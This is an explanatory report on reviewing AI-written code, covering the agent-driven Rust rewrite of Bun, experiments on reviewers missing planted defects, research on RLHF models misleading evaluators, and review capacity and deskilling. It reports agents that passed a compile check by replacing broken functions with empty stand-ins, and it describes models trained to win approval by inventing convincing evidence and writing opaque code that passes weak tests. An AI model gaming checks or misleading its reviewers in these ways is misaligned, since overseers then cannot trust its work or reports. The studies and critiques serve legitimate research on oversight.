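The third was Bun's existing test suite. Because Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, it could test the Rust version in the same way as the Zig one. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make a total of almost 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new code once the whole suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that he tested. He reports that nobody deleted or skipped a test, and he confirmed himself that the tests were running.

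At one point the agents satisfied a check without doing the work. Sumner had asked them to get every part of the program to compile, and they began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The compiler would not have caught these, because an empty function compiles, but the test suite would have exposed many of them later. The agents also added long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and reading their output for problems like these. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the behaviour had stopped.

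The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. A person would have to read more than one line a second, day and night, to finish them in 11 days. Sumner writes that he read the guide that told the agents how to translate, and "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. Otherwise he checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions and enforcing the guide. He doesn't say what share of the code he read, but most of it probably went into Bun without a person reading it.

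In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, but the question is a good one. Sumner lists 13 crashes and memory faults that his team fixed in the last Zig version alone, all of which the suite had missed even though it ran on every change.

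Part of the answer is that the test suite was used for a narrower purpose this time, to show that the new version did what the old one did. The Rust compiler also added a check for the faults the suite had been missing. Neither helps with a new translation mistake in behaviour that no test covers. Users had spent years reporting problems with the Zig code, and that process had to start again for mistakes of this kind.

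### What has gone wrong since

By July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 *regressions*, things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One of them involved an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true while a program runs. The Zig code had put a necessary operation inside one. The agents translated it into a Rust assertion that is left out of the finished product, so the operation was left out too. As a result, pages in some web projects stopped updating properly when a developer edited a file. The debugging version still worked because it keeps the assertions. (Kelley's complaints about the Zig code had included "abuse of assertions.") This kind of mistake is hard to catch in a review that consists largely of comparing the two versions, because the two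 lines look almost identical.

An agent caused another regression by setting the size of a storage block to 64, which it described in a code comment as a stand-in for the real value. That setting cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit. Every test had passed, presumably because none used a project that large.

Anthropic put the new version into Claude Code, its programming tool, on 17 June, and Sumner writes that apart from a faster start on Linux, "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Willison (2026) noted on 19 July that Bun 1.4.0, the first version in Rust, was still available only as a preview.

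More bug reports followed the stable release. In its notes for version 1.4.1, Bun labels at least 15 of the bugs it fixed as regressions from 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less gave up too early, and a command for deleting a folder and its contents produced an error. It is unclear how many of these regressions came from the translation, because version 1.4 also added many new features, according to Bun's announcement, and the notes do not give each bug's cause.

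Most of these faults caused an error or a crash, but a later one could go unnoticed. Version 1.4.1 introduced a bug in the part of Bun that combines many source files into one. In some cases it gave two variables the same name, and the resulting program failed to load. In others, according to Bun's notes for 1.4.2, the program ran but computed wrong values. The translation did not cause this bug, but a count of known regressions is most likely to miss bugs of this kind, because users have to notice that an answer is wrong before they can report it.

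The rewrite also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. When Bun combined the files of the same project 2,000 times in a row, the old version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory, while the new one levelled off at about 609. Prisma, a company that hosts databases and applications, had run into another defect in the old version. After a paused application resumed, Bun treated dead database connections as live, and new requests waited forever without producing an error. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer who tested the Rust version for the same failures and said that it handled them perfectly.

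Judging by these results, the translation probably improved Bun, especially its memory handling, which was the goal. The 19 regressions are also few for a change of this size. But both counts include only problems that someone has found.

### Working code can still be insecure

Most tests check whether a program does what its users want. Attackers look for things it does but shouldn't, and there are far more of these than anyone can list in advance.

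Sumner's team kept looking for such faults after the merge. It completed 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool and fixed what the tool found. It also began *fuzzing* the parts of Bun that read various file formats, feeding them huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any caused a failure. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes to code that had already passed the entire test suite. Some of those faults may have been in the Zig version too.

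Rust's protection also has gaps. Programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to allow operations that the compiler cannot verify, and Bun needs this to work with components written in other languages. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 places to examine in May. In July, about 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code was in unsafe blocks.

Sumner's team runs a growing part of the code through Miri, a tool that detects forbidden memory operations while a program runs. As with ordinary tests, a clean result covers only the runs that Miri observed, a limit described in Rust's documentation for the tool.

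Version 1.4.1 also closed a security hole that a test of ordinary behaviour could easily have missed. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it checks a certificate to make sure it has reached the right server. Bun could check the certificate against a name in the request instead of the address it was connecting to. In some applications, whoever sends the request supplies that name, so an outsider could influence which server Bun accepted as genuine. Bun's notes call this an insecure default and do not connect it with the translation. A test comparing this behaviour with that of Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to be compatible with, would have passed because, according to the notes, a standard Node.js component behaved the same way.

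## Do human reviewers catch the defects that tests miss?

Human reviewers catch some of the defects that tests miss, but they miss many others and seldom realize it. In experiments where researchers knew which work was flawed, people accepted about 30 to 70 per cent of the flawed work.

METR's maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, so reading code can reveal faults that tests miss. But METR could count only the faults its maintainers found. Researchers can count the faults reviewers miss by planting flaws, called *seeded defects*, and checking which ones the reviewers find.

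### Planting defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in code that an AI agent wrote for 36 people who knew some Python. Each participant used the agent to write six small functions a gym might need, such as one to build a waiting list and one to remove duplicate check-ins from a class register.

The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and one with an obvious fault that they caught. A comment also pointed to the obvious fault. A function had to pass the checks before participants could hand it in, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

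In the first round, participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28 per cent). In the second, they did so in 18 of 35 (51 per cent), because one participant didn't attempt a task. Over both rounds, they handed in 61 per cent of the functions with the silent defect still there.

Between the rounds, participants saw the results for their first three functions. One participant, who had failed a task despite thinking it had gone well, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Programmers get no such warning in ordinary work, so the first-round figure may better reflect normal behaviour. Practice could also explain part of the improvement.

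Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 missed cases (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the function met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for caught ones. Seeing their mistakes between the rounds did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in the second.

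People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better guide, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the one they caught. Participants who generally gave themselves high ratings did not spend more time or run more tests than the others.

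Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra five minutes came after they found the defect, because they then had to fix it and test the new version. The difference therefore doesn't show that slower checking would have caught more defects.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Participants rated their own skill, and only six rated themselves as beginners and seven as advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so regularly delegating work to agents may not teach people how to check it.

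### Where the checking broke down

One task was to calculate how much each gym member owed. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't affect it. The agent's function treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. If the gym charges a member 40 and later refunds it, the balance should be 0, but the function returns 40.

Rerunning the example in the task description would not necessarily reveal the defect. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but would not reveal it either, because the function handles cancellations correctly. To find it, a participant had to test a charge together with a refund, or read the refund code and see that it subtracted nothing.

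Nine of the 12 people who got this defect fixed it, the highest rate for any task. The lowest was 1 in 12, for a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. It used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so a class ending at ten and another starting at ten became a single class. To find that by testing, participants had to think to try two back-to-back classes. Participants on this task were still fairly confident, averaging 4.08 out of 5.

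Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases. From their counts, the 43 missed defects divide up as follows.

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
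| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants made checks beyond the compulsory ones, but often these could not have exposed the defect. Some asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. Participants were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round than in the first, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. They recognised the defect in 54 per cent of cases, up from 31 per cent.

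Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, compared with only 1 of 11 when a correct function came between the two. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more alert and that a single success undoes the effect, but they call the evidence suggestive because only six people account for the 11 cases.

If the effect of a visible failure simply wore off, the fix rate for silent defects should have returned to about 39 per cent, the rate among participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round. Instead it dropped to 9 per cent (one of 11 cases), which is another reason for doubt. The difference remained after correcting for task difficulty, but with so few cases, chance could account for much of it.

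The overall figure of 39 per cent is not an estimate of the share of defects programmers catch at work, because the study took place in a laboratory, used short functions, and 23 of its 36 participants rated themselves as intermediate. Detection also varied so much between the six defects that another six could have given a very different average. Since participants reviewed no human-written code, the study can't show whether AI-written defects are harder to find than human ones.

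### Do professionals do better?

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw a short function, which they could assume was correct, and an AI-written assertion meant to check its output. They had to decide whether the assertion described the function accurately.

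The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and accepted the other 51 per cent. If half of all assertions are correct, about 59 per cent of those they accept will be correct, so their approval adds little. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

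The gap was widest for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, each listed once. The faulty assertion worked as long as the first list had no repeated items. If an item appeared twice in that list, the assertion required it to appear twice in the output and so rejected a correct result. Only 10 per cent of the participants who saw this assertion spotted the error, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

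Adding an AI-written explanation of the assertion did not improve people's judgement overall. Explanations that omitted one of the assertion's conditions led to more errors than exact explanations did, and they made people more confident than they were with no explanation. These results cast some doubt on the idea that people could review an AI system's summary of its code instead of the code itself.

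Kaufman and colleagues also found no sign that experience or skill in Python made people more accurate, whereas *Looks Fine to Me* did. Both studies relied on participants' own reports of their experience or skill, and the tasks differed, so the effect of skill remains uncertain. The assertions came mainly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. The researchers chose functions for which a model had written at least one plausible but wrong assertion, so participants saw wrong assertions more often than they would have with a good model.

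*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. Telling them that an AI system rather than a person had written the revision made no statistically supported difference.

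That last result seems inconsistent with how programmers say they review code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61 per cent said they demanded more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human ones. If they still had doubts after a review, 44 per cent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 per cent for a human one. These answers may describe how people intend to review, or how they review a whole pull request from an agent they distrust, which is a bigger decision than accepting one revision.

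Records of real reviews fit the survey somewhat better. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people did 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were stricter or that the code had more problems, but in either case they don't show how many defects reviewers missed.

### When a model learns what reviewers approve

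In the experiments above, nobody had trained a model specifically to win its reviewers' approval. But many language models go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains them to produce answers that people rate highly. Usually a second model, trained to predict people's ratings, supplies most of the scores.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who check its answers. In one kind of task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained small models, with about seven billion parameters, and had people judge answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

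For the questions, the researchers tried two scoring models, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one that imitated the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems. For the programs, they first observed evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

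| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three cases, correctness barely improved. People approved more of the answers mainly because they accepted more of the wrong ones.

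After the training, the models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers to the questions and invented more convincing evidence. On the programming problems, some wrong programs passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. The programs were also harder to read, which pushed evaluators towards relying on tests. Christiano feared something close to this would happen if people rated code by running a few simple tests.

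The evaluators made an effort to judge correctly. Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct judgements, and they spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after its training and wrote more tests for them. But they had only ten minutes for each program and three for each question. The passages that the questions were about averaged about 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words, too much for most people to read properly in three minutes.

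### How well has that result held up?

Later researchers have disputed whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it gave the model being trained only the beginning of each passage, which wasn't enough to work out the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. It gave the scoring model none of the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to make its answers sound convincing.

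Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general-preference score. With the original set-up, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, gave both models the full passage and made a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent along with the score. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to guessing and the original pattern did not return. So the missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but may not fully explain why the model became misleading.

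According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators often have limited information too. Chandna and colleagues point out that Wen and colleagues never mentioned this in their paper. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. On the programming task, they found milder versions of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a tight length limit may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code.

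The critics accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they write that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. But they object to using this experiment as evidence of how strong the effect is in normal training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a 2026 paper, still treats Wen and colleagues' work as the closest earlier result to its own, but that citation is not a replication.

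Part of the result holds regardless of why the models changed. The human evaluators had the full passage, yet their false acceptance rate rose by more than 20 percentage points when the wrong answers came with better arguments, so a reviewer who catches most of one model's mistakes may catch far fewer of another's.

### Do people just check less when little is at stake?

People may check more carefully when more is at stake, in which case missing defects in a practice exercise is weak evidence that they would miss them in serious work. Nothing depended on whether the functions in *Looks Fine to Me* worked. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. The same researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described checking less when a task was minor, when they were short of time or when the AI had done well before. That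 is often sensible, since half an hour spent checking a script that someone will use once is mostly wasted.

The objection is right that detection rates depend on circumstances. The rise in detection from 28 to 51 per cent between the two rounds suggests that people find more when they have a reason to look. But people still missed about half of the silent defects in the second round, even though many had just learned of their own mistakes.

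Most participants who missed a defect were confident in the result, whereas people who knowingly check lightly should be less sure. Many ran extra checks but chose ones that couldn't reveal the flaw, so lack of effort wasn't their main problem. Higher stakes would probably make people run more checks, but it is less clear that they would make a programmer think to test two back-to-back classes.

Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $9 for a correct and fully confident judgement of a program and $1 for a fully confident wrong one, yet evaluators still accepted 30 per cent of the wrong programs even before the training. The sums were small, though, and the time limit kept evaluators from checking for as long as they wanted.

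There is less evidence from work with real consequences. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined security changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects. Many of the changes contained familiar weaknesses, such as flaws that let an attacker insert commands. Reviewers often merged these changes while rejecting others over minor issues. The study did not directly compare AI-written changes with human-written security fixes, so it doesn't show that reviewers were worse at judging the AI-written ones. But low stakes are an unlikely explanation for these misses.

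None of these experiments varied the stakes while keeping the defects the same, so they don't show how many more defects people would catch if the stakes were higher. Checking in proportion to the stakes is also difficult in practice, because the reviewer has to know the stakes before deciding how closely to look. The storage limit that some projects exceeded after the Bun rewrite came from a single number in the code. A reviewer skimming a million lines for the important parts would have had little reason to stop at it.

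## What happens to review when AI writes more than people can read?

When AI writes more code than people can read, the code either waits for a reviewer or goes into use with less review. At one software company that doubled its output per developer, the code mostly went into use with less review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

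### How much can a team read?

Suppose a team has 20 developers. Each changes about 5,000 lines of code a month, spends 20 hours a month reviewing colleagues' work, and can carefully read 250 lines an hour. The 5,000 lines are close to what developers at that company changed before its push for AI, but the hours and reading speed are assumptions. The team can review 20 × 20 × 250 = 100,000 lines a month, the same number it changes. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the output, then doubles it again, while the number of reviewers and their hours stay the same.

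| Lines written per month | Share read at 250 lines an hour | Share read at 500 lines an hour | Hours each reviewer needs to read everything at 250 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 20 |
| 200,000 | 50% | 100% | 40 |
| 400,000 | 25% | 50% | 80 |

Reading twice as fast only postpones the shortfall by one doubling. Developers could also spend more time on review, since AI now does much of their writing. They might manage eighty hours, which is about half a working month, but after one more doubling, review would take up the whole month.

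At the real company, the average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. At 250 lines an hour, reading one developer's monthly changes would have taken 21 hours at the start of that period and 50 hours at the end. Line count is a crude measure of review work, because a long file that a program generated may need no reading, while one line in a payment system may need an hour of review.

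### A company that doubled its output

The company sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A study by He and colleagues uses the company's internal records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain all of that increase. The researchers compared developers before and after they took up AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the rise didn't come from developers cutting their work into smaller pieces. The researchers could not measure how useful the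 extra code was.

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. On average, each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
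| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, but a smaller share of them. For every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, 11 went without human review. It now produces 310 in the same time, and about 99 go without. The number that people reviewed rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

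The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers who approved without comment may still have read the code carefully and had nothing to say. Reviews with comments also became slower. Nine in ten of those pull requests were finished within about 63 hours before the surge and within about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass that review queue, some through automatic approval.

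This is only one company, and it is unusual because it had many new projects and did not limit what developers could spend on AI tools. He et al. regard its gain in output as an upper bound for the industry.

### What does a steady revert rate show?

The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, or rollbacks of earlier changes, also fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality here, because the review itself had changed.

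Reverts are more informative because they come after the merge but, like Google's rollbacks, they reflect only the problems that somebody noticed. The revert rate is the share of changes with a serious defect multiplied by the share of those defects that somebody notices and reverts. If 4 per cent of changes have defects and half of those are reverted, the rate is 2 per cent, and it is still 2 per cent if 8 per cent have defects and a quarter are reverted. A flat rate could therefore mean that quality held, or that there are more defects and people find a smaller share of them. The second is plausible when fewer people have read the code and could trace a fault to it. Developers may also revert less because AI has made it quicker to write a fix than to undo a change.

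He and colleagues partly tested that last possibility. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project in the week after merging an AI-written change than in the week after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than busy with repairs. This makes a surge in quick repairs unlikely. However, the researchers could not tell which fix belonged to which change, and they looked only two weeks ahead. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that they cannot rule out harm to quality.

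Later changes to agents' code are just as hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites Rahman and Shihab's finding that developers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that a larger share of the modifications are corrections. Perhaps agents' code needs less adapting, or perhaps people avoid touching code they don't know until it breaks.

Companies that sell engineering tools publish much more alarming numbers. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, a software engineer's essay, passes on data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request rose by 243 per cent, and merges without any review rose by 31 per cent. Osmani himself warns that Faros sells into this market. A seller gains when the problem looks large, and its customers may have come to it because they already had that problem. Readers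 usually can't check what the seller counted as an incident either. (He and colleagues can't share their company's data, but they explain how they counted and publish their analysis code.)

Sellers of AI reviewers, by contrast, benefit when human review looks unnecessary. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) mentions industry reports that 80 per cent of pull requests get no human comments once AI review is switched on. Among the 3,109 pull requests it studied, developers merged 45 per cent of those that only AI had reviewed and 68 per cent of those that only people had reviewed. These merge rates don't test the 80 per cent figure, and people may have ignored the less important changes. But they suggest that when people don't comment on a pull request, it is often because nobody was interested in it, rather than because the AI review was good enough.

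### How many of the agents' changes does nobody review?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, a peer-reviewed conference paper by Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks). It found that 61 per cent had no recorded review, 23 per cent had reviews only from AI agents, and 16 per cent showed some human participation. The 61 per cent figure is the most widely quoted on this question.

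"No recorded review" means nobody left a comment. Duma and colleagues could not detect silent approvals, so they counted them as unreviewed. By that definition, many of the changes that people approved at He and colleagues' company would also count as unreviewed. Votazz's *AI Writes Half Your Code Now*, a software seller's blog post, drops this distinction and reports the result as "no review at all".

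The 16 per cent figure, however, probably overstates how often a person evaluated the code. It includes cases where someone wrote only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") or told an agent what to do next. Instructions to agents made up 28 per cent of the human comments.

In projects with both kinds of pull request, 69.9 per cent of the agents' and 69.2 per cent of the humans' had no visible human involvement, so the 61 per cent figure doesn't show that people neglect AI-written code in particular. But among the pull requests that were reviewed, 25 per cent of the human-written ones had only human reviewers, compared with 8 per cent of the agents'.

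Review may be becoming more common on GitHub. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed merged pull requests over time. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 per cent, the same as for those written by people. The reverse happened at He and colleagues' company. However, for 40 per cent of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 22 per cent for human-written ones. Whether agents' work gets independent review more or less often than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. The developer didn't write the code and can therefore see it fresh, but if they misunderstood the task when they assigned it, they will probably misjudge the result too.

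### More code, but not many more releases

Much of the extra code does not lead to finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. They estimate that adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised *commits* (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 per cent, and *releases* (packaged versions for users) by only 30 per cent.

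Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which software passes through stages, from lines of code to releases, and each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Fitted to the effects of autocomplete, the model implies that if one stage's output grows by a factor of *A* and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of (0.75*A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Doubling the first stage's output raises the next stage's by 43 per cent, and even unlimited output raises it by no more than 59 per cent. They call the model highly stylised. Its "human effort" covers design, coordination and deciding what to release as well as review, so it can't show how much of the limit is due to review.

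The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly stable, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps are worse or users have no more time for apps than before.

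When too few people are available to review changes, the delay can protect users by keeping unfinished work from reaching them. That protection ends when an organisation deals with the backlog by letting changes skip review.

### Can reviewers concentrate on the risky changes?

Most code may never have needed careful reading, in which case it matters little that people now read a smaller share. Review was already light before AI wrote much of the code. At He and colleagues' company, people had commented on only 39 per cent of pull requests before the target. Osmani argues that teams should stop reviewing everything to the same depth. Under his approach, a settings change would get an automated check and a glance, but a change to payments would need tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who knows that system. Osmani asks AI agents to sort incoming pull requests by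 risk, then decides what to merge.

Light review is sensible, and it may be unavoidable with output growing so quickly. But it used to be a second look at code that its author had already thought through. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code" when reviewing an agent's work. If that developer only skims the code, no person will have read it carefully.

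The benefit of targeting depends on how well the team can tell which changes are risky. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, 40 of them with a serious defect, and can read 250 carefully. Suppose its reviewers catch half the defects in what they read, roughly the rate in the better rounds of the experiments with planted and known errors. If the team picks changes at random, it will read about 10 of the defective ones and catch about 5. If it ranks changes by risk and 80 per cent of the defective ones fall in the top quarter, it will read 32 of them and catch 16, compared with 20 if it read everything. But if output doubles again, the same team will be able to read only the riskiest eighth.

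To support sorting changes in advance, Osmani cites a January 2026 study of 33,707 pull requests by agents. The study used simple signals, such as file types and the size of the change, to predict which pull requests would take the most work to review, and by his account this worked well. Such predictions can save reviewers from spending an hour on a sprawling change that the agent will abandon at the first criticism. But they don't measure risk, since a short change with a hidden flaw may take almost no work to review because nobody sees the flaw.

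A poor ranking can also look like a good one. If people read only the changes ranked as risky, nearly all the defects they find will be in those changes, even if the others contain many more. To find out whether the ranking works, the team has to read a random sample of the changes ranked as safe.

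## Do people lose the ability to judge work they no longer do?

People get worse at skills they stop practising, but there is little direct evidence so far that AI has weakened experienced professionals' judgement. There is better evidence that people who let AI do an unfamiliar task learn less about it, and so know less when they later have to check such work.

A reviewer with plenty of time may still be unable to judge the work, either because it is beyond her, as university mathematics is beyond many good school teachers, or because she has lost the ability, like a teacher who hasn't done algebra for twenty years. Regular practice would help the teacher who has forgotten her algebra but would do little for one who has to mark a doctoral thesis.

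### Why supervisors need practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation takes away the practice operators need for the work left to them. In an automated plant, operators watch the controls and step in when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots in both directions. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may have become a novice again. She also has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual.

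Knowledge fades in a similar way. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants, who had once run them by hand, were relying on skills that later generations would never acquire. She had no data on those later generations.

Her paper also covers work that outgrows human ability. She asked how an operator can know which of a computer's decisions to accept when the computer makes them because human judgement isn't good enough. Practice doesn't solve this problem. To keep skills from fading, she suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

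### Did AI make experienced doctors worse?

The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the system only on some days.

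The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms.

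This was not a randomised comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many of the examinations in the study. The doctors may have been rushed, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones barely changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that these results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

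Most of the fall in the detection rate also came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be due to chance. An unusually high rate tends to fall back towards the average even if nothing else changes, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres that started with high rates.

Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate with AI, 25.3 per cent, was higher than the rate without AI in the same months but lower than the doctors had achieved before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate AI's benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group have already got worse. But both rates would also have been lower if patients in the later period had fewer adenomas, or if doctors had less time for each patient.

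*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less well-tested measure than adenoma detection.

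| Doctors | Detection rate before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval rules out a fall as large as the Polish one, but not a fall of five points. The less experienced doctors seemed to improve after the AI was removed, but the gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. These doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

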